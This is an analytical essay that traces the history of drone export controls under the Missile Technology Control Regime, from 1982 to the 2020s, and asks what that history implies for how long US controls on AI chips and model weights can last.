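# What the history of drone export controls implies for controls on AI chips and model weights

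## How export controls work, and why drones are compared with AI

On 15 September 2025, the US State Department announced that it would review requests to export large military drones much as it reviews requests to export piloted fighter jets. The wording of the international rule on such drones, which dates from 1987 and groups them with missiles, did not change. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) reports that the US acted alone, partly to avoid losing the market to Turkey and China. The US now also restricts exports of advanced AI chips and has tried to restrict exports of trained AI models. Its decision to loosen a drone rule backed by 35 governments raises the question of how long these AI controls can last.

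Drone controls are a useful comparison for AI controls because the starting conditions look similar. In both cases, American companies led the technology, the US government set a technical threshold and refused many sales above it, and the buyers it refused had good reason to find another seller or build their own. Drone controls also have a record of almost four decades, compared with about four years for chip controls. But different governments back the two sets of rules for different purposes, and drones, chips and model weights spread in different ways. Anyone using the history of drone controls to forecast the effects of AI controls needs to consider these differences as much as the similarities.

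### Licences, lists and thresholds

An export control is a legal requirement to get a government's permission, called a licence, before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. In the United States, the State Department licenses weapons, including most large military drones. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, licenses goods with both civilian and military uses, including AI chips. *Export Controls—International Coordination* (Casey 2023), a report for Congress, lists three practical purposes that American controls have served: keeping certain foreigners from getting an item, keeping certain sellers from exporting it, and showing disapproval of something done abroad. The first is the most common, and it is the purpose of both the drone and the chip controls.

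Officials start from a control list, a list of items that need a licence. Since no list can name every product, many entries set a threshold, a technical figure above which the control applies. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), the arrangement behind the 1987 drone rule, uses two figures, range and payload. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, a missile or drone that can fly 300 km and carry 500 kg is in Category I, the most restricted class. One with the same range but a smaller payload is in Category II, where governments decide case by case.

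A threshold lets exporters know exactly what is controlled, but it also lets engineers design products to stay under it, and it becomes outdated as ordinary products improve. In August 2026 the US government raised the flight endurance limit for drones on the Commerce Department's list from 30 minutes to three hours. CPM Defence Network's *Die USA wollen die Drohnen-Exporte stärken* (2026) attributed the change to know-how having spread so widely that hobbyists now have it.

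The licensing policy determines how officials treat an application. Under case-by-case review, they weigh the buyer, the use and the risks. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse by default, and the applicant has to show why the sale should be an exception. For Category I, the MTCR guidelines call for "a strong presumption to deny", with approvals only rarely. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a survey by a Washington think tank, notes that the same presumption, applied to chip sales to China, turns a formal licence requirement into a ban in practice. The MTCR website, however, says "Export licenses are not bans". Both are right, because a control's force depends largely on the officials' default answer, which a government can change without changing the list or the threshold.

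Catch-all controls cover some of the items that control lists miss. Under these controls, an exporter needs a licence for an unlisted item if the government has warned that the buyer may want it for a forbidden purpose. An exporter who already knows of such a purpose has to report it. MTCR partners made catch-all controls compulsory for themselves in 2003, for anything that might help to deliver nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The United States extended this approach in October 2022, when BIS applied an end-use control to the production of advanced chips in China. Until then, according to CSIS, US end-use controls had covered only weapons of mass destruction.

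When a government approves a sale, it can demand end-use assurances. Under the MTCR guidelines, the buyer's government promises to use the item only for the stated purpose, not to modify or copy it without consent, and not to pass it on. For a Category I drone, the promise must be binding between governments, and the exporting government is responsible for ensuring that the buyer keeps it.

Export controls don't help much if the buyer can get something comparable from a country that applies no such control, which is called foreign availability. The seller loses the order, while the buyer at worst gets a lower-quality product. Congress has required presidents to take account of foreign availability since 1969, as Casey recounts. The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* now states that unilateral controls on items widely available from foreign sources "generally are less effective".

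### Who applies the control

This is why governments that impose controls want others to do the same. A unilateral control is one that a single country applies. Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official, calls a control plurilateral when like-minded countries impose it with some coordination outside the formal regimes, and multilateral when the members of one of the four main regimes, such as the MTCR, agree to it by consensus. The meanings of these terms have changed over time. Casey points out that CoCom, the Cold War committee through which most NATO members and a few other allies restricted trade with the Soviet bloc, had "Multilateral" in its full name but would count as plurilateral today.

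A closed group of governments can name an adversary and act against it. Opening the membership brings in more of the world's suppliers, but also governments with opposing aims. Russia, for example, is a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which former CoCom members and others set up in 1996 to cover conventional arms and dual-use goods.

Seven governments founded the MTCR in 1987, and it now has 35 members, called partners. Other countries can declare that they follow the guidelines, as China did in 1992, but these adherents have no say in decisions. By its own account, the MTCR is an informal political understanding rather than a treaty, with no secretariat and no provisions for verifying that partners comply. Partners decide by consensus on the guidelines, the control list and who may join, but each partner decides export licences under its own law. A partner considering a sale that another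 partner has refused should consult that partner first. The guidelines prohibit outright only the export of factories for Category I items. The decision on any other transfer remains "the sole and sovereign judgement of the Government".

A company that ignores the MTCR guidelines breaks no law unless its own country has written them into law. The United States has done so through the Arms Export Control Act and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Changes to the text require consensus, so any partner can block one. SIPRI (2022), the Stockholm peace research institute, observed that agreement has become even harder since February 2022, when one partner, Russia, launched its full-scale invasion of another, Ukraine. But each partner applies the guidelines at its own discretion, and no other partner can stop it from applying the unchanged text in a new way. A government that no longer likes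 the rule will therefore find it far easier to reinterpret it than to amend it.

The main controls on AI chips, by contrast, are American rules with partial support from allies. BIS imposed them alone in October 2022, on items that no multilateral regime had listed. The regimes were poorly suited to controls aimed at China. CSIS estimates that adding an item to the Wassenaar list can take up to three years, and Wassenaar's founding document rules out measures against any particular state. The Netherlands and Japan followed in 2023 with their own, narrower controls on the machines that make chips. Unlike the United States, neither country barred its citizens from helping Chinese firms make advanced chips, and Japan did not adopt a presumption that export licences would be denied.

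The United States tries to make up for missing partners with the foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to goods that foreign firms make with American technology. CSIS reads the December 2024 version as treating practically every chip in the world as American in origin. No ally has a comparable rule. It gives Washington more power over foreign companies than any government ever had through the MTCR, but only while those companies need American technology. CSIS quotes an official who said after the October 2022 announcement that the controls would "lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us".

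### Drones, chips and weights

A large military drone such as the American MQ-9 Reaper is an aircraft that a crew flies from the ground. It can watch an area for many hours and carry missiles and bombs. The MTCR's founders wrote the 1987 rule to slow the spread of nuclear weapons by restricting what could deliver them, not to control either of these uses. In 1992 the partners added chemical and biological weapons. *Uncrewed military systems*, a teaching unit on arms control from Nonproliferation eLearning, explains that people in 1987 expected drones to be another way to deliver such weapons, not a cheap platform for ordinary munitions.

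The MTCR does not cover piloted aircraft, and its guidelines repeatedly use the words "other than manned aircraft." An F-16 would easily exceed both Category I thresholds, but it is exempt. This exemption is why it mattered so much in 2025 that drones would, as Reuters (2025) reported, count as fighter jets instead of missile systems. Experts disagree about how serious the risk is that buyers could turn some drones into cruise missiles. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) records warnings about it going back at least 25 years, as well as two RAND reports, from 2014 and 2018, that played it down.

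An AI chip is a processor designed for the large amount of arithmetic that AI models need. The best-known type began as a graphics processor, and developers link thousands of them in a data centre to train one advanced model. BIS rates these chips by total processing performance (TPP), a measure of speed adjusted for the precision of the arithmetic. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that computing power, or compute, is unusually well suited to government intervention. Large data centres are hard to hide, sellers can withhold chips, officials can measure them, and a few firms dominate key steps of production. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the lithography machines needed to make the most advanced chips. Drone production has no obvious bottleneck like that, and Turkey learned to build its own drones after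 it failed to buy American ones.

The controls also differ in purpose. MTCR partners want to keep a type of weapon carrier from spreading, whoever the buyer is, while the chip rules are aimed mainly at China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes an effort to limit the compute that companies headquartered in China can get for frontier AI models, both military and civilian. In December 2023, Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said the United States was a couple of years ahead of China and added, "No way are we going to let them catch up."

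A chip, unlike a drone, can be useful to a customer without being shipped to the customer's country. A Chinese company can rent time on chips in a data centre outside China, and in November 2026 BIS issued a rule to stop companies from avoiding the shipment restrictions this way (BIS, 2026).

Model weights are the long list of numbers that training produces and that the model needs to work. Training may take thousands of chips, but the weights are stored as a file that can be copied to a drive or sent over a network. Sastry and colleagues class trained models, along with data and algorithms, as inherently difficult to control because they are easy to share and one person's use doesn't leave less for others. A control on weights is meant to stop a rival that could not buy the necessary compute from getting the model that the compute produced.

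Standard export controls are hard to apply to model weights. Nobody can count the copies of a file the way an inspector can count drones in a hangar, and a promise not to copy the file means little once one copy has leaked. When a developer releases an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, there is no buyer whose purchase a government could license.

### Durability in law and durability in practice

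A control can fail in two ways, and often not at the same time.

A rule is durable in law if it still stands and officials still apply it as intended. It stops being durable if it is repealed or if officials decide not to enforce it. It also stops being durable in a country that reinterprets it to allow what it was meant to stop. In the United States, for example, BIS created an entry for model weights in January 2025 as part of a package called the AI Diffusion Rule. It announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the package, but removed the entry only in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster recounts. The control was therefore in the published regulations for 22 months but in effect for at most four.

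A control is durable in practice if it still keeps the item from its intended targets. A rule can remain in force and fail this test. In July 2019 Japan began to require individual licences for exports to South Korea of hydrogen fluoride, fluorinated polyimide and related chemicals. Japanese firms responded by moving production to subsidiaries inside South Korea, according to a World Bank analysis that CSIS cites. This was legal. Nvidia also found a way around US controls after October 2022 by selling Chinese customers slightly slower chips, which BIS came to regard as "nearly comparable" for training AI models.

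An export control that fails in practice can end up being loosened in law. Once refused buyers can buy elsewhere, the home industry can argue that the control hurts only domestic companies, and the government has a reason to relax it. The Congressional Research Service reports that advocates of looser drone rules have argued along these lines, while others have replied that the MTCR's standards are widely considered effective and should be protected.

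It is harder to judge whether export controls have worked for drones than for chips, because the answer depends on what the drone controls were meant to prevent. If a government that Washington has turned down buys a large armed drone from China and uses it with ordinary missiles, it has clearly got around the restriction on large drones. It is much less clear that the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) has failed, since its stated purpose was to prevent the spread of new delivery systems for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and the Congressional Research Service finds it unclear whether any country is seeking drones in order to build cruise missiles. The chip rules have a narrower target and so face a harsher test, which is how much compute Chinese developers can get from any source and by any route.

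## 1982 to 2003: how drones came to be controlled as missiles

The MTCR grew out of American worry about which countries would be able to deliver a nuclear bomb. By the late 1970s Israel, Libya, South Korea, Taiwan and India were all developing rockets, and Washington suspected that their nuclear programmes were partly military. According to *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation* (Bowen, 1997), all of these rocket programmes relied on components, know-how and machinery from a small number of mostly industrialised countries, and much of what they bought also had civilian uses. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency warned in its annual report for 1980 that a buyer could collect American missile technology "component by component" through normal commercial licences.

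Countries that depend on foreign suppliers for missile technology are vulnerable to export controls, so the Reagan administration chose to restrict supply. On 30 November 1982 Reagan signed a classified directive, the White House's *Nuclear Capable Missile Technology Transfer Policy* (1982), which required US agencies to refuse exports that would help another country's strategic missile programme. The directive applied to any unmanned vehicle, "rocket-powered or air-breathing", that carried a nuclear warhead or that someone could reasonably modify to carry one beyond the immediate battlefield, even if its maker had built it for another purpose. An air-breathing engine burns fuel with outside air, as an aeroplane's does, so the directive already covered cruise missiles and larger drones.

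The directive required officials deciding a case to consider other sources of the item, with a view to talks with those suppliers to "preclude foreign availability". It also told officials to seek cooperation from supplier countries in general. The talks with the other six governments ran from 1983 to 1987, according to Bowen.

### From an American directive to a rule for seven governments

Richard Speier, who joined the Office of the Secretary of Defense in 1982 to start its non-proliferation policy office, helped design and negotiate the MTCR and wrote the main first-hand account of the talks. *The Missile Technology Control Regime* (Speier 1995) traces the American effort from late 1982 to the agreement among the Group of Seven. In the foreword, Vann Van Diepen, who later led US work on the MTCR for almost 15 years, describes the negotiation as "bottom up" policymaking, in which working-level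 experts did the work with support from officials just below cabinet rank. He also warns that the account reflects Speier's perspective, including a dislike of the State Department.

Space rockets were a major obstacle to agreement. They use nearly the same technology as long-range ballistic missiles, so missile controls that exempted them would have had a huge gap. But controlling them meant restricting civilian goods, upsetting developing countries and endangering legitimate joint space projects. Bowen reports that the United States needed about 18 months to persuade all its partners.

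The governments also worried about losing business to each other. When they announced the regime on 16 April 1987, the White House (1987) said that common guidelines and a common list would prevent "commercial advantage or disadvantage" for any of the seven. The rules did not protect them from competition by the Soviet Union, which dominated the trade in complete missiles, or by China, neither of which took part. The official explanation was that Washington wanted to settle the rules with its closest allies before inviting others. Bowen thinks it more likely that American officials expected Moscow to be uninterested or hostile, because it earned money and influence from its missile sales.

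### Why fighter aircraft were left out

Governments already had two ways of handling dangerous exports. They sold fighter aircraft to friends but not to rivals, whereas they tried to limit the number of countries with nuclear weapons, friendly or not. The 1982 directive fell between these approaches. It was meant to hinder the spread of nuclear-capable missiles in general, but the president could exempt friends and allies case by case if they promised not to pass the technology on.

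The agreed text moved closer to the nuclear model. The guidelines in the U.S. Government's *Missile Technology Control Regime* (1987) apply to transfers to "any destination" outside the exporting government's control, with no general exemption for allies. A friendly government that wanted a large drone would face the same presumption of refusal as an unfriendly one.

Piloted aircraft can also deliver nuclear bombs, and an administration official had to explain at the regime's launch why it did not cover them. Bowen records two reasons. Missiles offered far greater "speed and surprise", and comparable controls were not feasible for a world aircraft market that was decades old and worth tens of billions of dollars a year.

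The first reason applies well to ballistic missiles but poorly to drones. The Predator, an American drone later used in Afghanistan, flew at about 80 knots (150 km/h), slower than most light aircraft. The second reason is about what governments could realistically control. In 1987 they could still easily put large drones under a strict rule because hardly anyone was selling them. The text did not provide for drones acquiring a market like the one for fighter aircraft.

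China exported missiles, while the United States and its allies exported aircraft, and it objected that the line between the two favored the countries that had drawn it. "Limiting missile exports without limiting fighter plane exports is clearly a double standard," a Chinese vice foreign minister said in 1995. China had a commercial interest in this objection, but the regime's founders had themselves given the size of the aircraft trade as a reason for drawing the line there.

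### Where 500 kg and 300 km came from

Both figures in the threshold come from assumptions about a new nuclear power's first weapons. The founders assumed that a relatively unsophisticated nuclear warhead would weigh at least 500 kg. They chose 300 km because it matched strategic distances in the smallest regions where a country might use nuclear missiles, which Bowen takes to mean primarily the Middle East. On these assumptions, a missile that fell short of either figure would be a poor way to deliver a first-generation bomb.

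Both figures apply regardless of what a drone is for. The 1987 list explicitly includes "target drones", which gun and missile crews use for practice, and "reconnaissance drones", which carry cameras and other sensors. The reason, according to an explanation of the regime published by Iran Watch, is that a reconnaissance drone is interchangeable with a cruise missile in the same way that a space rocket is interchangeable with a ballistic missile. An aircraft that can carry half a tonne of cameras for 300 km can carry a warhead of the same weight just as far.

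The technical annex of July 1994, included with the U.S. Government's *Missile Technology Control Regime* (1993), defines "capable of" as suitable for a particular purpose, even if nobody has configured or modified the equipment for it. An exporter therefore could not avoid the rule by showing that a drone had no bomb racks.

The concern had some basis in history. Gormley and McMahon explain in their mid-1990s study of cruise missiles that engineers made the first winged missiles by adapting drones or shrinking piloted aircraft. In the 1980s, Iraq had a programme to turn the Italian Mirach 600 drone into a cruise missile (Gormley and Speier, *Controlling Unmanned Air Vehicles*, 2003). Gormley and Speier also note that modern drones, especially armed ones, were at most being designed when governments negotiated the major arms agreements.

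The 300 km range threshold did little to distinguish one drone from another. An aircraft flying at 80 knots covers that distance in about two hours, and the Predator could stay up for 24 hours or more, long enough to fly about 3,500 km at that speed. For almost any drone that armed forces use for long surveillance flights, the category therefore depends on payload alone.

### The rules for exporters

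Category I covers complete systems and their main subsystems, such as rocket stages, engines, re-entry vehicles and accurate guidance sets. Any larger system that contains one of these subsystems normally becomes Category I as well. Category II is a much longer list that includes propellants, composite materials, flight instruments and test equipment, and most of the items on it have civilian uses. Category II was aimed at countries that could not buy a missile and would try to build one.

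Gormley and Speier explain the outright ban on exporting Category I factories by saying that it makes no sense to have a non-proliferation regime "that allows the creation of new suppliers." The ban could stop a partner from selling a drone factory, but a country could still build one with its own engineers, because the MTCR restricts exports, not domestic programmes.

For everything else on the list, the 1987 guidelines gave licensing officials five factors to weigh:

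- concerns about nuclear proliferation
- the capabilities and aims of the buyer's missile and space programmes
- how much the item could contribute to a nuclear delivery system
- the likely end use, including the buyer's assurances
- any relevant multilateral agreements

The partners later added a sixth factor, the risk that items could reach terrorists. The MTCR (2017) handbook links this concern to the attacks of 11 September 2001. None of the factors covers the exporter's alliances, the buyer's need for surveillance or the chance that another country will make the sale.

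The US Commerce Department calls the partners' commitment to respect each other's refusals a "no undercut" policy. The policy slows proliferation and keeps members from gaining an unfair commercial advantage over each other, but it has gaps even inside the regime. Gormley and Speier found that the Commerce Department could reject an application outright without referring it to the State and Defense Departments, and that officials might then fail to invoke the policy. A bigger problem is that a supplier outside the regime has made no such commitment, so the more carefully partners respect each other's refusals, the more orders are left for that supplier.

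In 1992 the partners agreed to the largest change to the rules, extending them to chemical and biological weapons, and it took effect in January 1993. These weapons can be much lighter than a crude nuclear bomb, so 500 kg no longer made sense as a lower limit. The partners kept that limit for Category I but added a Category II entry for any complete missile or drone with a range of 300 km, whatever its payload. They also extended the strong presumption of denial to missiles of any size, listed or not, that a government judged to be intended for weapons of mass destruction.

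This brought most of the world's drones into the regime. A survey cited by Gormley and Speier counted more than 600 types of drone from at least 40 countries, nearly 80 per cent of which could fly more than 300 km one way. For these smaller drones, however, the exporter only had to review exports case by case.

### Trading payload for range

The range of a missile or drone depends on its payload. A ballistic missile with a lighter warhead goes further on the same fuel, and a drone can carry extra fuel in place of some of its payload, or the reverse. If governments looked only at advertised figures, a manufacturer could describe a powerful missile as one that flew 290 km with a heavy warhead and leave the customer to fit a lighter one. The 1994 annex therefore required governments to consider "the ability to trade off range and payload".

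This became a serious dispute over the M-11, a ballistic missile whose technology China had supplied to Pakistan. China said the missile, which had a range of 280 km, did not exceed the regime's limits. The United States answered that with a smaller warhead it could fly more than 300 km and still carry more than 500 kg. After two rounds of American sanctions, China accepted in 1994 that the rule covered any missile with the inherent capability to carry 500 kg for 300 km, whatever combination of range and payload its maker had demonstrated or advertised.

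The table applies the rule to systems from this period. The Scud-B and M-11 figures are from Bowen, and the others are from Gormley and Speier.

| System | Payload and range | Category | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scud-B, Soviet ballistic missile | 280 km | I in practice | A lighter warhead extends the range; Bowen counts North Korea's exports as violations |
| M-11, Chinese ballistic missile | 280 km | I on the US reading, which China accepted | It could carry over 500 kg past 300 km |
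| BrahMos, Indian-Russian cruise missile | 200 kg, 300 km | II | The payload is far too small and there is no spare range to trade |
| Lakshya, Indian target drone | about 450 kg, 600 km | II on these figures, possibly I | It has twice the necessary range and might exchange some fuel for 50 kg more payload |
| Predator, as flown in 2002 | two Hellfire missiles, 24 hours or more at 80 knots | II | The range is ample but the payload is small |
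| Predator B, later the MQ-9 Reaper, planned long-wing version | about 450 kg of weapons plus two external fuel tanks, 42 hours | I | Exchanging some of the fuel for weapons takes the payload past 500 kg |
| Crop-dusting drone with a range under 300 km | varies | Not on the list in early 2003 | Partners were considering a new Category II entry for spraying drones |

The Lakshya and the Predator B are both close to the payload limit, so their classification can depend on how much of their fuel is counted as exchangeable for payload. The partners did not adopt definitions of "range" and "payload" until 2002. They also stated that the exporting government, which has an interest in making the sale, was solely responsible for determining a system's range. Gormley and Speier thought this weakened the definitions.

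### What the regime achieved against ballistic missiles

The MTCR started badly. In the winter of 1987–88 it emerged that many West European firms, some from countries that had just signed up to the guidelines, were supplying Argentina's Condor II, a rocket with a planned range of 800 to 1,000 km. Firms in Sweden and Switzerland, which were not yet members, were helping too. American intelligence concluded in July 1988 that the project was ultimately meant to provide Iraq and Egypt with 200 missiles each. That year China was also found to have sold Saudi Arabia missiles with a range of 2,700 km.

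Enforcement improved after 1989. The United States pressed Italy and West Germany to tighten their export controls, and MTCR membership grew to 22 countries by January 1993. In November 1990, Congress overrode the administration's objections and required sanctions on American and foreign companies that took part in prohibited missile trade, although the president could not impose them if another member government had authorised the export. A month later the administration adopted a catch-all control for missile projects, which the Commerce Department had resisted because foreign competitors would not face the same rule. American exporters had reason to complain until the MTCR made catch-all controls compulsory in 2003.

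Bowen credits this stronger regime with several successes. Argentina announced the end of the Condor II in 1990, largely because of the embargo and American diplomatic pressure. Work on Brazil's space rocket nearly stopped for lack of foreign technology. Taiwan and South Korea suspended their space launch projects, and Israel ended its missile work with South Africa. By January 1993, he writes, Russia and China had stopped the exports of complete ballistic missiles that violated the guidelines.

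The controls made missiles slower and more expensive to build, though rarely impossible, and that was enough to deter governments that had other uses for the money. South Africa gave up its space rocket in 1993 partly to ease its way into the MTCR and partly because it had concluded that the rocket could not compete commercially. American officials had been making the commercial argument too, with the help of a RAND study that called the economics of such programmes "miserable". Sanctions, diplomacy and poor business prospects also discouraged these programmes, so it is hard to say how much of the result to credit to the MTCR.

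Countries determined to get missiles still got them. North Korea continued to supply Iran and Syria because missile sales were a major source of its income, and further sanctions had little effect on a country already isolated and under embargo. India and Israel had started their missile programs before 1987 and had already absorbed enough Western technology to continue on their own, though Bowen believes that India would have gone much further without the embargo. China did not sell complete missiles but, according to American reports, it helped Pakistan build a factory for them.

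Even so, the controls seem to have limited what many of these programmes could build. Bowen endorses the analyst Aaron Karp's observation that countries such as Iran, Iraq and North Korea were mostly stuck with technology derived from the Scud and one other old Soviet missile. Only Brazil, Israel and India had got beyond it, and all three had started early. A panel under Robert Gates, a former director of central intelligence, was more cautious. In December 1996 it called the MTCR a positive influence but thought that US intelligence had relied too heavily on it to keep missile technology from hostile states.

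The regime also used incentives to attract members. From 1993 the Clinton administration let new members keep civilian space rockets and made them eligible for American space technology, which critics said was turning the MTCR into a "missile supermarket". Russia joined in 1995 without giving up its long-range missiles, after Washington had linked Russian cooperation to access to the commercial satellite launch market and the International Space Station. The United States could make this offer because Russia wanted access to markets that Washington influenced. It had no equivalent offer for North Korea. South Korea wanted to join partly to escape a 1979 agreement with Washington that limited its missiles to 180 km, and to build up to the MTCR's 300 km threshold instead.

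### The case for tighter drone controls in 2003

Cruise missiles and drones got much less attention than ballistic missiles during the 1990s. They were also harder to control. Bowen pointed out in 1997 that much of their technology was more widely available, partly because more than 70 countries already had anti-ship cruise missiles. Gormley and McMahon had argued earlier that cheap satellite navigation removed the main obstacle to building cruise missiles that could hit targets on land. Such missiles had previously needed sophisticated guidance and detailed terrain maps, which were mostly limited to the superpowers.

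By 2003 the United States had used armed Predators in Afghanistan and Yemen, and Gormley and Speier saw two trends with opposite implications for export controls. Armed drones let a military watch a target for hours and strike it precisely, a use far removed from mass destruction. But drones were also growing larger, and larger drones could carry nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Gormley and Speier feared that governments would loosen the rule to make drones available for precise strikes, and would end up spreading drones that could deliver those weapons.

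They first pointed out that a Patriot interceptor cost $2 million to $5 million, compared with $200,000 for a cruise missile or $50,000 for a small kit aeroplane converted into a drone. An attacker could therefore exhaust the defence by sending enough of them. Some expensive air defence radars filtered out slow objects near the ground to keep their displays clear, and about 65 per cent of drones had engines that kept them slow. An engineer in New Zealand was building a cruise missile in his garage for less than $5,000 and documenting it on a website to show how easy the technology had become.

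The argument about cost and numbers has held up better than some of the evidence about intentions. Gormley and Speier relied partly on American claims in early 2003 that Iraq had developed a drone that might spray biological agents. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles of biological weapons there.

For smaller drones, they wanted the control list to add drones with a given level of stealth, flight control systems that turn piloted aircraft into drones, decoys and jammers that help drones get past defences, and a wider range of jet engines. Partners were already considering an entry for drones that could spray more than 20 litres and either fly themselves or be flown beyond the operator's sight. The Wassenaar Arrangement covered some short-range drones that the MTCR missed, but it had no strong rule for refusing sales, and its civilian drone controls would lapse in December 2004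 unless every member agreed to renew them.

Gormley and Speier wanted to keep the strong presumption of denial for large drones and work within it. The rule already allowed rare exports, and the Bush administration had adopted a confidential interim policy for them in early 2002. They worried most that if governments relaxed Category I for drones, exporters of space rockets, which could be turned into long-range ballistic missiles, would ask for the same treatment.

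As a last resort, they drafted an exception for unarmed drones. A government could look more favourably on a sale if the maker had designed the drone to be recovered and reused and not to carry weapons, and if the buyer had all the equipment needed to control it and analyse its data. These conditions were meant to make the drones too expensive for anyone to buy many of them as cruise missiles. They admitted that the exception did not cover armed drones, which buyers would increasingly want, and could see no reasonably safe way to loosen the controls on large ones.

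They preferred that suppliers instead sell the service and keep the aircraft. The supplier's staff would operate and maintain the drone while the customer directed the flights and received the pictures. Israel's air force was already buying surveillance by the hour from a private company under a similar arrangement, and countries that needed a satellite in orbit routinely paid for a launch without buying the rocket. A customer that insisted on owning the hardware would, in their view, be giving a strong sign of bad intentions.

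That last inference seems too strong. A government might want its own drones because it doesn't trust a foreign supplier to keep flying for it in a war, or wants to develop an industry. Gormley and Speier did acknowledge other weaknesses. Some supplier governments might be careless about controlling the aircraft, useful technical knowledge would almost certainly leak to the customer, and a civilian contractor who flew a drone into a combat zone might legally become a combatant.

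## 2001 to 2022: American refusals and the rise of other suppliers

In 2001 the United States carried out its first drone strike, in Afghanistan. Armed forces had long used drones to find targets, but they needed other weapons to hit them. Arming the drone removed a step, because the crew of an unarmed drone must pass what it sees to the operators of another weapon, usually through a command post (Sanders, Holderness and colleagues, *Rising Demands and Proliferating Supply*, 2023).

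Other governments soon wanted armed drones too. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) had sought armed Predators since at least 2005, according to a leaked American cable cited in *Predator UAV Cleared for Wider Export* (2011), a report from the aviation news service AIN. Another cable noted Saudi interest. Many of the countries that wanted armed drones were fighting insurgents, but *Who's prone to drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022) found that threats such as terrorism explained only part of the demand, and that states seeking status were also more likely to pursue armed drones.

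### Who could buy American drones

The United States limited exports of its armed drones almost entirely to Western Europe. Before 2011 it had exported the Predator and the larger Reaper only to Britain and Italy, AIN reported. By April 2017, according to the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, it had sold armed or armable drones to five countries: Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain.

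Even these allies often had to wait for the weapons. Britain, France and Italy started with unarmed drones and later armed them or planned to. Washington gave Italy permission in November 2015, but Woodhams found it unclear whether Italy had ever armed its drones (*Weapons of choice?*, a 2018 paper for the UN's disarmament research institute).

The United States also sold the Global Hawk, a very large unarmed surveillance drone in Category I, to NATO and South Korea. In total it had approved the sale of 103 large drones by 2018, according to a RAND Corporation report for the Pentagon, as summarised by the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative newsroom. Washington could therefore overcome the strong presumption of denial for a close ally when it wanted to.

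According to Breaking Defense (2018), the United States refused requests for American drones from its Arab partners Jordan, the UAE, Egypt and Saudi Arabia, which then turned to China.

General Atomics, which makes the Predator and the Reaper, offered these customers the Predator XP as a compromise. It had the radar, cameras and long endurance of a surveillance drone but nowhere to attach a missile. The US government cleared it for the Middle East in 2011, and General Atomics' *UAE Air Force & Air Defence Signs Contract With IGG* (2013) announced the first sale, to the UAE. Even an unarmed drone needed a State Department licence and a review against the MTCR's criteria. AIN's *General Atomics Plans Predator XP Deliveries to UAE* (2015) put the first deliveries in mid-2016, more than three years after the announcement.

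### Why Washington refused

American officials usually gave the MTCR as the reason for their restraint, but several other things also stood in the way of sales. Jordan is the best documented case of a refusal under the regime. Even there, the MTCR's presumption of denial was only part of the Obama administration's reason for opposing a sale of Reapers, according to the Stimson Center.

Congress also blocked a sale of Predators to the UAE in 2002, Woodhams reports, and later blocked requests from other countries that went on to buy from China. But in April 2017 a bipartisan group of members asked the Trump administration to sell Reapers to Jordan and the UAE, arguing that the two would otherwise turn to China or other suppliers.

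Human rights concerns also counted against some buyers. Sanders and colleagues found that China often sold to countries that could not easily get American armed drones because of Washington's humanitarian and arms control concerns. In the Gulf, American officials also had to consider the regional balance of power. When the State Department finally approved armed drones for the UAE in November 2020, DSCA acknowledged in its official notice, *United Arab Emirates MQ-9B Remotely Piloted Aircraft*, that the sale would "alter the basic military balance" in the region.

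The refusals reflected a general unease about exporting a new kind of weapon. Thomas Kelly, a State Department official, told reporters at an arms fair in Abu Dhabi in 2013 that "caution" was Washington's starting point on drone sales. "We're not pushing armed systems right now to other countries," he said, The Express Tribune reported. The Federation of American Scientists' *UAVs* suggests that Americans also saw drones as the latest advance in military technology, which would have made them reluctant to share it.

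The Predator case suggests that the MTCR was not the only obstacle to selling the UAE armed drones. AIN reported that by 2011 the Predator had moved from Category I, which carries a strong presumption of denial, to Category II. Washington could then have sold the UAE an armed Predator without facing that presumption, but it offered the unarmed XP instead.

Two sales stalled even after the United States reinterpreted the rule in July 2020, which supports the same conclusion. The United States approved the UAE's $2.97 billion order for 18 armed MQ-9Bs, a newer version of the Reaper, that November but later suspended it, according to AIN's *STOL Predator/Sky Guardian Variant Attracts Emirati Interest* (2023). Qatar asked for four of the same drones and was still waiting more than a year later. Qatari officials complained that nobody would tell them why, according to Janes' *Qatar frustrated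 by slow US response to MQ-9B request*. The MTCR no longer required the United States to presume against either sale. In earlier years, the rule may have given officials a convenient reason to refuse a friendly government without telling it that they did not trust it with the weapon.

### Israel and China

Israel was the leading exporter when the period began. Sanders and colleagues calculated that it supplied 73 per cent of the drones and loitering munitions delivered between countries from 2001 to 2010, measured by estimated production cost. A loitering munition is a small drone that circles until its operator finds a target, then dives into it and explodes. Israel was not an MTCR partner but said it followed the guidelines.

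Israel mostly sold drones for surveillance. Its censors restricted discussion of its own armed drones until 2022, which made them hard to advertise, although it reportedly sold drones capable of carrying weapons to Germany and India under special agreements. Most governments in the Middle East, and many in Africa, had no diplomatic relations with Israel, so they were unlikely to buy its drones. Saudi Arabia and Iraq could not get armed drones from the United States and would not get them from Israel. The first country willing to sell them armed drones would therefore face almost no competition.

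China, another MTCR adherent, delivered fewer than ten drones and loitering munitions abroad from 2001 to 2010 and nearly 300 over the next decade. Pakistan was an early customer, ordering 50 armed drones in 2011, according to Madhavan's *The Sky's the Limit*, a study from the Takshashila Institution in Bangalore. By 2018 China had sold armed drones to at least nine countries.

Chinese drones were cheap and came with few conditions. Xu Guangyu, a retired Chinese general, considered it an advantage that China did not "make demands over other governments' status and internal policies." The Majalla essay *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* quotes him and appears to draw on the data behind the study by Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann.

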